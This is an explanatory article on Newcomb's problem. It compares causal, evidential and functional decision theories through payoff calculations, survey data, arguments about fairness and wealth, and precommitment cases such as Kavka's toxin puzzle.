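# Newcomb's problem and the case for logical decision theories

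## Newcomb's problem and its two standard answers

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected one-boxing and left that box empty if he expected two-boxing. He has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

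Most of the debate has been between two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, and it recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility given that one performs it, and it recommends one-boxing. A newer group, the logical decision theories, also recommends one-boxing, because on these theories an agent should choose as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs or someone models it. The best known is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to both older theories.

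William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratories in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from Newcomb's friend Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, at what Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended" (Slate, *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and in 1969 published the first article on it, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". In his version both boxes were opaque, as Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). He gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, only the agent's "enormous confidence" in it. Later writers made one box transparent to make the problem easier to tell, and specified an accuracy, often 90% or 99%.

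Two possible acts and two possible predictions make four payoffs:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

With a good predictor, the $1,001,000 and the $0 are rare, because each of them requires a mistaken forecast.

### Two principles that collide

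The first of Nozick's two principles is to maximize expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet on a fair coin that pays $8 for heads and costs $4 for tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $8 − 0.5 × $4, or $2, so an agent who cares only about the money should accept it. Discussions of Newcomb's problem usually measure utility in dollars, which assumes that an extra $1,000 is worth as much to a millionaire as to someone with nothing.

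The second principle is dominance. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Each column of the payoff table is one such state. If the opaque box is full, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. The original argument for two-boxing uses no probabilities, only the fact that the money is already in the box or it is not, and either way the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

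Dominance reasoning can fail, however, when a choice affects the chance of landing in each column of the table. Suppose someone who enjoys smoking draws up a table with the columns "gets cancer" and "does not get cancer". Smoking dominates because it adds its pleasure in each column, but the argument is worthless if smoking causes cancer. Whether an act dominates also depends on how one divides the possibilities into columns. Schmidtz and Wright redraw the Newcomb table with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 in the first column and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000. Neither act dominates, and an agent who is confident that she is in the first column will want to one-box.

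A sensible restriction is to use dominance only when the probabilities of the columns do not depend on the act, but "depend" can be meant evidentially or causally. Learning that the agent one-boxed would make it far more likely that the box was full, so the contents depend evidentially on the act. They do not depend on it causally, because her reaching for one box does not put any money in it. EDT holds that evidential dependence should guide choice, and CDT holds that causal dependence should.

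### The evidential calculation

EDT weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. The value of an act a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | a) × U(o), where U is utility. Richard Jeffrey developed this theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), partly to handle cases in which the state of the world varies with what the agent does. One can also read the rule as advice to perform the act one would be most pleased to learn one had performed. Jeffrey saw no practical difference between wanting an act as a piece of news and wanting it as a deed, since the agent "makes the news".

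Let r be the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that she forecast whichever act the agent in fact performs. Given one-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability r. Given two-boxing, it is full only if the predictor erred, which has probability 1 − r. The two values are therefore:

- One-boxing: r × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

At an accuracy of 99%, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the first figure as $999,000 at one point, but they give $990,000 when they do the same calculation for FDT.) At 90%, the values are $900,000 and $101,000. Setting the two expressions equal gives 2r × $1,000,000 = $1,001,000, so one-boxing is worth more whenever the accuracy r exceeds 50.05%.

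EDT's case for one-boxing relies on a predictor who is reliable about both one-boxers and two-boxers, so r should not be read as her overall accuracy. If 99% of people two-box, a forecaster who predicts "two boxes" for everyone is right 99% of the time, but she never fills a box, and EDT recommends two-boxing against her. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with the related observation that even if 90% of the people a predictor expects to one-box do so, she may not have expected one-boxing from 90% of those who one-box. The standard problem assumes the second kind of reliability.

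### The causal calculation

A causal decision theorist also maximizes expected utility, but she changes the probabilities. She supposes that she performs an act, lets the supposition alter whatever the act would cause, and leaves everything else as it was. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is P(o | do(a)), the probability of o if one intervenes to bring a about. In Newcomb's problem the prediction lies in the past, so the intervention does not touch it. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. It is the same p whichever act she considers:

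- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 for every value of p, so the expected-utility calculation restates the dominance argument.

An agent who is sure that she will two-box against a 99% accurate predictor should set p at 0.01. CDT and EDT then both value two-boxing at $11,000, but CDT values one-boxing at $10,000 and EDT values it at $990,000. They differ on one-boxing because they disagree about whether the agent, when she imagines taking one box, should also imagine that the predictor probably foresaw that choice.

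Nozick supported the causal answer with cases in which following the evidence looks absurd. In one, which Schmidtz and Wright retell, Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease linked to a genetic leaning towards academic life, and Tom did not. Joe would like to be an academic, but he reasons that becoming an athlete would make it less likely that Stu is his father, and so less likely that he will fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on this basis, because nothing Joe does can change who his father is. If the contents of the opaque box are as settled as Joe's parentage, one-boxing looks like the same mistake. Nozick admitted that the example has a flaw, because Joe's wish to be an academic is already evidence about his genes, and once he takes account of it, his choice of career may give him no further evidence. Jeffrey also considered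 such problems to be, on their face, a difficulty for his theory. In *Decision* he describes them as cases where one's acts are "mere symptoms" of conditions that one would bring about or prevent if one could.

Causal decision theorists can accept that one-boxing would be good news. James M. Joyce, one of CDT's leading defenders, distinguishes an act's auspiciousness (its value as news) from its efficacy (its power to bring about good results). An agent who woke up with no memory of her choice could reasonably hope to learn that she had one-boxed, since she would then almost certainly be rich. Joyce thinks this explains why people feel torn over the problem, but that only efficacy should count when deciding what to do.

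### What the predictor must be like

An imperfect predictor is enough to make EDT and CDT disagree. It only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time and equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. The threshold is this low because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the amount in the transparent one. If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time. An infallible predictor would, if anything, make the problem less clear, because two of the four payoffs would be impossible and one might doubt whether the agent had a choice. With a fallible predictor, all four payoffs are possible and the dominance argument can be stated in full. To rule out the trick of deciding at random, say by tossing a coin, Nozick also stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to do this.

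The predictor studies the agent beforehand and learns what sort of chooser she is. The agent's character leads to both the prediction and the choice, so the two match although neither causes the other and nothing travels backwards in time. Forecasting how a close friend will vote works the same way. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection, Spencer suggests that realistic versions of the problem might arise in monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas, where two people must each decide whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do.

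If there were backward causation, one-boxing would cause the box to be full, so CDT would recommend it too and the puzzle would disappear. The same would happen if a hidden trapdoor removed the million when the agent reached for the second box. Even suspecting such influence can be enough. Suppose the agent gives probability q to the hypothesis that her choice reliably controls the contents of the box, and the remaining probability to the contents being fixed. By CDT's calculation, one-boxing then has an advantage of q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so a causal decision theorist should one-box if q is greater than one in a thousand. Similarly, Schmidtz and Wright would in practice take both boxes if they knew that the choice had no influence, and only the opaque one if they could not rule it out. The standard problem therefore has to stipulate that the agent is certain there is no such influence,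 though it would be hard to stay certain after watching the predictor succeed repeatedly.

### How opinion divides

Nozick put the problem to friends and students. Nearly everyone thought the answer was obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was, with many on each side "thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". Martin Gardner described the problem in *Scientific American* in 1974 and invited readers to write in. Of the 652 who did, 483 (74%) said they would one-box. Two controlled studies, in 1979 and 1992, also found majorities for one-boxing, though with only 19 and 40 participants.

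Some of this support may come from people who tacitly assume that the choice affects the money. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects these earlier results and adds two online experiments. In the first, 84.8% of 99 participants one-boxed. In the second, 66.3% of 92 participants two-boxed. For the second experiment, the experimenters added a sentence saying that the predicting machine gathers its information before the agent arrives. They also asked comprehension questions about all four payoffs, whereas the first experiment's questions covered only the two in which the machine is right. They suspect that the questions made more difference than the added sentence. The experiments cannot confirm this, because the second also recruited from a different website, and both excluded about seven in ten of the people who took part, mostly for failing checks on attention or understanding.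 The safest reading is that non-philosophers' answers depend heavily on how the problem is presented, and so are poor evidence for either side.

Professional philosophers, unlike Gardner's readers, favour two boxes more often than one. Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.0% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. These shares exclude the 714 respondents (40% of the total) who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer it. PhilPapers cautions against comparing the figures directly with those of its 2009 survey, which drew on a different population.

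Specialists are much less divided. Among the 48 decision theorists in the 2020 sample, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Each person accounts for about two percentage points, but a few changes of mind would not reverse the result.

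## The argument from payoffs

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that most one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 while most two-boxers leave with $1,000, as anyone who knows the set-up can foresee. Philosophers name the argument after the taunt one-boxers use to make it, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers accept the figures but deny that ending up richer means having chosen better, so much of the dispute is about how to evaluate a choice.

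### Three scores for each choice

One can score a choice on the assumption that the opaque box is full, on the assumption that it is empty, or before the prediction, when its contents are still open. For a predictor who is 99% accurate, the scores are:

| | Given a full box | Given an empty box | Before the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| **Two-boxing** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

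With the contents held fixed, one-boxing always pays $1,000 less than two-boxing. This makes it causally suboptimal, meaning that another available act does better when one holds fixed everything the act does not cause. One-boxing is also globally optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected payoff when one scores the agent's whole policy before the prediction. Its expected payoff is then $979,000 higher than that of two-boxing. A policy specifies what the agent would do on each thing she might observe. In the standard problem the agent observes nothing that bears on the contents, so her policy is either to one-box or to two-box.

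Both descriptions are true of a group of 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers in which the predictor is wrong about one person of each kind. Ninety-nine one-boxers and one two-boxer find a full box, and the two-boxer does best among them. Ninety-nine two-boxers and one one-boxer find an empty box, and the two-boxers again do better. Yet the one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000, because nearly all the full boxes went to one-boxers. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Compared with two-boxers, one-boxers gain $980,000 on average by finding more full boxes and lose $1,000 by leaving the transparent box.

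The scores before the prediction are the same as those in EDT's calculation. However, EDT uses everything the agent knows when she chooses, whereas the global score averages over everything she might have come to know. The results differ if, for example, she can see into both boxes.

Both sides accept the numbers, and even a causal decision theorist would use the last column to judge a future choice. As Gallow explains in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, an agent following CDT ignores correlations between her options and states beyond her control when she evaluates a present option, but takes them into account when she evaluates a future one. She would therefore commit to one-boxing if she could do so before the prediction. The two sides disagree over which column measures the rationality of a choice made after the prediction. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's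 Problem*, objects that CDT separates what an agent ought to do from what she ought to hope for.

### The premises

The argument from payoffs has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One-boxers predictably end up with more money than two-boxers.
2. Newcomb's problem is fair: its payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do in it, and not on how she decides.
3. The right test of a theory of choice is how its followers fare in fair problems.
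4. So one-boxing is rational.

Arif Ahmed, who has written a book-length defence of EDT, and Huw Price support a shorter version in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (2011). They challenge CDT on the basis that one can know in advance which acts have the better return. According to Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, they reason that one-boxing has the higher average return and everyone can see that it does, so CDT commits its followers to a foreseeably worse option and it is rational to choose the other one. This version has no premise about fairness, so it is open to the objection that almost any rule would look good in a problem built to reward it.

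The description of the problem implies that one-boxers end up richer, but it is harder to show from this that they choose rationally. Defining the rational act as the one with the highest expected return would assume what the argument is supposed to prove, because, as Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), "expected return" here is just another name for the quantity EDT maximizes. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is that they choose rationally and two-boxers do not. A two-boxer then has to explain the difference in wealth some other way.

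### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early causal decision theorists, offered another explanation in 1978. If a good enough predictor chooses to reward irrational behaviour, the people she rewards will be rich and irrational. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He replied that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", since there was no million in the box when they chose. He preferred to call irrationality "pre-rewarded", so that nobody would think the choice caused the reward. Joyce took the same position in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999).

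Lewis did not expect this reply to move a one-boxer. He considered whether a predictor could reward what EDT itself counts as irrational. Suppose she announces that she will leave the million only for people she expects to make the irrational choice. If that choice were one-boxing, then one-boxing would be strong evidence of a million, and EDT would count it as rational after all. The same contradiction arises if the choice is two-boxing. If EDT ranked the two acts equally, neither would be irrational and she would never leave a million, but then two-boxing would be $1,000 ahead and the acts would not be equal. No such predictor is possible, so an evidential decision theorist can deny that anyone could reward irrationality in this way without taking the agent by surprise. Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff, in which each side can keep its view without contradicting itself. His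 proof concerns a single choice and what the agent expects when making it, so it does not show that followers of EDT could never do worse on average over several choices.

Wells develops the causal reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque one if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, one-boxes every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, two-boxes every month and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer, but she makes a bad decision each month, because she could have had the extra $1,000. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan and fills the box for people with a neural property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. He argues that E explains the one-boxers' wealth just as eye colour explains Blue's.

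Wells still thinks wealth can be evidence of good decisions. In his Coin Toss case, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and people who pay lose $2,000. Everyone has the same chance of a good box, so the difference in wealth reflects the quality of their choices. Wells would thus accept a version of the third premise, but he thinks a comparison is fair only if the agents have equal opportunities, and that in Newcomb's problem they do not.

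Bluecomb shows that people can get rich while choosing badly, but the comparison with Newcomb's problem is open to question. Blue would find the million even if the observer knew that she was going to two-box, whereas someone whom Newcomb's predictor expects to two-box finds an empty box. As Wells notes, EDT also recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb to anyone who knows the colour of her own eyes, because her choice then gives her no further evidence about the contents. A one-boxer can therefore agree with Wells about Blue and still maintain that eye colour is unlike the property that determines the contents in Newcomb's problem, which is closely tied to the choice itself.

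In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues against the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. He starts from a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. A neurosurgeon, Black, has put a chip in Jones's brain. If the chip detects a pattern of activity that must occur before Jones can decide to vote for McCain, Black intervenes and makes him vote for Obama. Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, and Black does nothing. Philosophers who use such examples typically hold that Jones still had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

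Ahmed then gives Jones a machine with two buttons. Button O pays $1,000 and button M pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that must precede a decision to press M, Black reprogrammes the machine so that either button pays an additional $1,000,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M is one-boxing. Black does not interfere with the choice, so Jones has an opportunity to press M. By the reasoning of the voting case, he has no opportunity to press M without getting the million. He therefore has an opportunity to get the million, even if he presses O and leaves with $1,000. A two-boxer can avoid this conclusion by insisting that Jones could have voted for McCain, which is why Ahmed states it as a conditional. The example also requires a predictor who never fails to reward a one-boxer, so it does not apply directly to a predictor who sometimes fails to do so.

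Yudkowsky and Soares give a different answer to the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They agree that one can design a problem to reward any rule, however bad. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. These followers would prosper if a predictor rewarded them and no one else, and this would be no reason to adopt the rule. But the rule also does badly in other problems, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that EDT does too, because following it can mean giving up a harmless pleasure that merely correlates with a disease. They argue that without such independent evidence against a new theory, one cannot dismiss it by calling one-boxing irrational, because whether one-boxing is rational is the point in dispute.

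They also reject the analogy with alphabetical decision theory. The alphabetical predictor pays people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor pays them for the act they are expected to choose. An agent can one-box because of EDT, FDT or a superstition about boxes and still find the million, as long as her choice is predictable. She can choose what to do even if she can't choose her decision procedure. This is a good answer to the analogy but a weaker one to Gibbard and Harper, whose complaint does not require a predictor who looks at people's theories. A causal decision theorist can hold that leaving $1,000 behind is irrational whatever the agent's reasons, and that the predictor rewards people in advance for doing it.

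### Defining a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. This definition excludes a mind-reader who pays people for following EDT, or for what they would do in some other problem, such as $1,000,000 for anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do best in every problem. They suggest that FDT matches or beats its rivals in all fair problems, and they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair one in which it loses.

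Nozick's original problem fails this test because his rule against deciding at random means that two agents who both take one box can receive different payoffs depending on how they decided. One can fix this by supposing that the predictor can foresee coin tosses.

A harder case comes from Yudkowsky and Soares themselves. Someone has a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows FDT, and punishes every player who does the same thing as the copy. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, and Eve, who follows EDT, might win. Yet the game meets the informal definition of fairness, because the payoffs depend only on what each player does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the game is intuitively unfair to Fiona. They would compare her result with Carl's in a game that punishes people for acting like Carl. But they have no principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into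 the corresponding problem for another.

One possible repair is to require that the rules refer to players only in general terms. Each player would then have to act differently from a copy of herself, and everyone would lose. Newcomb's problem would still count as fair, because the predictor models whoever is playing. But this requirement treats Fiona and Carl as facing the same problem even though their copies may act differently. A two-boxer will reject that, since she thinks an agent with a full box and an agent with an empty one face different problems.

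The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, raises a related objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks what it means for the outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it concerns what would happen if she acted differently, causal decision theorists will accept the criterion but deny that Newcomb's problem meets it, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the box, which she cannot control. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT's followers do best in many fair problems, but calls it "very special and peculiar" and "tailored to FDT".

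The objection is right about the fairness premise. Both sides can agree that a problem is unfair if it rewards people for the theory they hold. But to count Newcomb's problem as fair, one must also accept that the agent's behaviour settles the prediction, which causal decision theorists reject. The premise can therefore persuade only people who have already given up CDT's view of what the agent controls.

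Schwarz also gives a case, Procreation, in which he thinks FDT's followers do worse. An agent is certain that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT advises him to have them. A follower of CDT has no children and a much better life. A defender of FDT might call the case unfair because the payoff depends on the father's decision as well as the son's. That reasoning would also make a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think exactly alike unfair, since each one's payoff depends on what the other does. Yudkowsky and Soares count FDT's cooperation in that problem as one of its successes.

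### What counts as doing better

Two-boxers can accept that good choices tend to make people richer. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a two-boxer, Chloe, who looks for a better way to compare her results with those of a one-boxer, Erica. The predictor is 90% accurate, so over many rounds Erica finds a full box nine times in ten and Chloe only once in ten. Chloe proposes comparing the two choices over the same series of boxes. One-boxing would average $100,000 in Chloe's series, $1,000 less than she gets, and two-boxing would average $901,000 in Erica's series, $1,000 more than Erica gets.

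Chloe's measure has a problem in another game, where a predictor puts $100 behind whichever of two doors the player is predicted not to choose, and is right 80% of the time. Someone who always chooses the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by choosing the white door in the same rounds. The measure therefore counts choosing the black door as irrational, and by symmetry choosing the white door too. Gallow has Chloe revise her view until she arrives at a new causal theory, on which the sign of rationality is the wealth one creates in the long run, not the wealth one ends up with.

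Evidential decision theorists also disregard wealth in some cases. In Gibbard and Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing whatever the agent sees, although people who would leave the $1,000 behind generally end up richer. An evidential decision theorist can answer that someone who sees a million and someone who sees an empty box have different evidence, and so face different choices.

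This answer raises the question of when two people face the same choice, which Schwarz treats as central in *Why ain'cha rich?*. Ahmed groups people by the information they have when they choose, and by that grouping one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz groups them by all the relevant facts outside their control, including the contents of the box, and finds that two-boxers do better. Defenders of FDT group together even people who see different contents, which puts FDT ahead of both rivals when the boxes are transparent. Ahmed objects that nobody can justify Schwarz's grouping without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but says the same is true of the other two groupings.

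EDT also seems to leave its followers poorer in some problems. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win. If she will win, a bet on the Red Sox pays $1 more, and if she will lose, it loses $1 less. EDT therefore always recommends the Red Sox, at an average loss of 70 cents, while CDT recommends the Yankees, at an average gain of 70 cents. Ahmed and Price reply that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts.

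Wells tries to avoid such objections by giving everyone the same chance of a good box. He adds a predictor and a light to his Coin Toss case. The predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box. She turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and she expects the agent to take it for free, and off if it contains the invoice and she expects the agent to pay. Otherwise she tosses a coin to decide. The agent may look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

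If the light is on, an agent who pays $3,000 for the box can be certain that it contains the cheque, so she gains $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the invoice, and her expected gain is about $2,667. EDT therefore recommends paying, and it recommends the same if the light is off. An evidential decision theorist who foresees this will spend $2,000 to avoid looking at the light and then take the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Ahmed disputes this result in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He argues that Wells's example could describe four different decision problems, and that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each.

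According to Weatherson, Ahmed's complaint is that the two agents know different things about their own later choices, so the comparison is not like for like. Weatherson points out that this would also undermine the original argument, because a one-boxer expects to find a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. He also offers a game to which the complaint does not apply. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces Up or Down. A demon who has predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin landed. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are:

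| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads, Up** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, Down** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, Up** | 40 | 28 |
| **Tails, Down** | 0 | 44 |

Every theory recommends Up after heads. After tails, EDT recommends Down, which pays 44 if the demon has predicted it, while a predicted Up averages 34. But the announcement then reveals how the coin landed, and the player averages only 42. A causal theory due to Gallow recommends Up after tails as well. The demon then learns nothing about the coin and has to guess at random, so the player averages 127. If the payoff of 400 were less than 60, EDT would again do better, even though that payoff is available only after heads and the two theories disagree only about tails.

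Weatherson thinks the argument from payoffs is about which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset. EDT and CDT both judge a choice by what can still happen once the agent faces it, so he thinks EDT's defenders cannot coherently use the argument. He leaves open whether it could support a theory that rejects this way of judging choices. FDT is such a theory, and Schwarz grants that selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes if they followed it. An engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would have reason to consider this, although FDT's success would depend on the environment, and someone might set out to punish its followers. Schwarz prefers to compare how theories perform across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. Selfish followers of CDT generally do better by that measure, but he admits he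 cannot prove that it is the right measure.

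## Causal decision theory judged by its own standard

A causal decision theorist can dismiss the argument from payoffs because she rejects its measure of success. Other arguments are meant to avoid this reply by using CDT's own calculations. Some describe agents who follow CDT and would pay to prevent themselves from following it later. Others describe agents who follow CDT and make a choice that CDT rates as worse than an alternative as soon as they have made it.

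### Two offers of precommitment

A precommitment is a step taken in advance that binds one's later choice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a follower of CDT two precommitments to one-box. The first takes effect before the predictor forecasts her choice. Because it would influence the forecast, she counts that influence when calculating her expected payoff, and she would pay up to $979,000 to be bound if the predictor is 99% accurate. The second is offered after the prediction, when it could only cost her $1,000, so she would refuse it even for free.

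The second offer would bind her not to smoke. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. She turns it down because it would deprive her of a pleasure without improving her chances of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares, citing the philosopher Simon Burgess, conclude that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to choice, though defenders of CDT often treat one-boxing and refusing to smoke as the same mistake.

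A causal decision theorist can explain the difference causally. A bond made before the prediction influences it, but a bond made afterwards can't, and no bond influences the lesion. The two offers therefore show that a follower of CDT has reason to make herself predictable while this can still affect the prediction, but not that she has any reason to one-box afterwards.

### An agent that rewrites itself

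A computer program could go further and replace its whole method of deciding. Suppose that a program follows CDT and can rewrite itself at noon. In the evening it will face Newcomb's problem twice, with separate boxes and separate predictors, each 99% accurate. The morning predictor scanned the program at nine o'clock and has already filled her opaque box or left it empty. The afternoon predictor will scan it at three. Let p be the program's probability that the morning predictor's box is full. At noon, CDT values the possible successors as follows:

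| | Morning predictor | Afternoon predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **Successor one-boxes** | p × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| **Successor two-boxes** | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |

The rewrite affects only the afternoon scan, so CDT recommends a successor that two-boxes with the morning predictor and one-boxes with the afternoon predictor. If the morning predictor could also foresee the rewrite, p is 0.01 and the program earns $1,001,000 on average. A program whose successor one-boxed both times would earn $1,980,000 on average, but at noon CDT assigns that successor an expected value $1,000 lower than the one it recommends.

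By evening the two problems look alike, because in both a reliable predictor has left and the money is either in the box or not. The successor treats them differently only because one of the scans happened before noon. If the program could have rewritten itself at eight in the morning, it would have chosen a successor that one-boxed both times. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an agent following the correct theory of choice would choose to keep following it. They think one can praise CDT for revealing its own flaws, but that a theory which implies its followers should abandon it for future problems is a poor candidate for the correct account of rationality.

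Any theory can fail this test. If a mind-reader offered $1,000,000 to everyone who gave up FDT, giving it up would be the right choice according to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that offer unfair, but causal decision theorists reject their account of fairness. A causal decision theorist can also regard the rewrite as an ordinary act with ordinary effects. Installing a useful program may be rational even if the program sometimes makes irrational choices.

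### From binding oneself to acting unbound

These results support one-boxing only with the further premise that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to do it without being bound. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a version of this premise, that an agent should predictably behave as though she had made the precommitment. They argue that the act is what matters in practice, and that precommitments require foresight and may cost money.

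The toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, is a hard test of the premise. A billionaire offers an agent $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will be in her account by morning. She can keep it without drinking the toxin. The rules forbid tricks such as hypnosis or a side bet that would give her a new reason to drink. Kavka thought a rational agent would find it very hard to win the money, because she knows she will have no reason to drink by the afternoon, and she cannot intend to do something just because having the intention would earn her money.

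If the rules allowed it, she would gladly bind herself to drink. The premise then implies that she should drink even if she is not bound and has checked that the money has arrived. The philosopher David Gauthier accepted this kind of conclusion, arguing that it can be rational to carry out a plan that one was better off adopting. One advantage of his view is that someone who believes it can form the intention and collect the money. But to most people, making oneself ill for money already in the bank looks like a clear mistake, and anyone who agrees has a counterexample to the premise.

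The puzzle also shows that the premise supports more than one-boxing in the standard problem. A follower of EDT would also refuse the toxin once she had seen her bank balance, since drinking it would no longer give her evidence about the money. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, make a similar point about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Before the agent looks, EDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing, but once she has looked, it recommends two-boxing. They conclude that it would be hypocritical for an evidential decision theorist to criticize CDT for this sort of inconsistency.

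The premise is false in its unrestricted form. If the billionaire paid people only for signing a binding contract to drink, signing might be sensible, but drinking without a contract would earn nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares's condition that the behaviour be predictable helps by focusing on cases where the reward depends on the expected act. But it does not explain why someone who can no longer influence the prediction should choose as if she could.

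According to Yudkowsky and Soares, who cite a 2015 conversation for Joyce's view, Burgess and Joyce both hold that this inconsistency over time is rational. Burgess and Joyce think an agent may wish she had bound herself to one-box and still be right to two-box. Similarly, a homeowner whose house has burned down can wish she had insured it, although she has no reason to insure it now. This position is coherent, and Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that a causal decision theorist can easily justify it.

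Another defence of CDT is that a theory is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when its followers cannot bind themselves. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued for this in 2004 with cases such as Satan's apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve will be expelled from Eden if she eats infinitely many of them. Each piece is worth eating whatever she does with the rest, since eating one more never turns a finite number into an infinite one. Eve should bind herself to some large finite number if she can, but Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne think that if she can't, her ruin does not show that she reasoned badly. Christopher Meacham replied in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and he suggested rejecting it. The principle would, for example, excuse CDT in Newcomb's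 problem, where its followers lose the million only if they had no chance to bind themselves in time.

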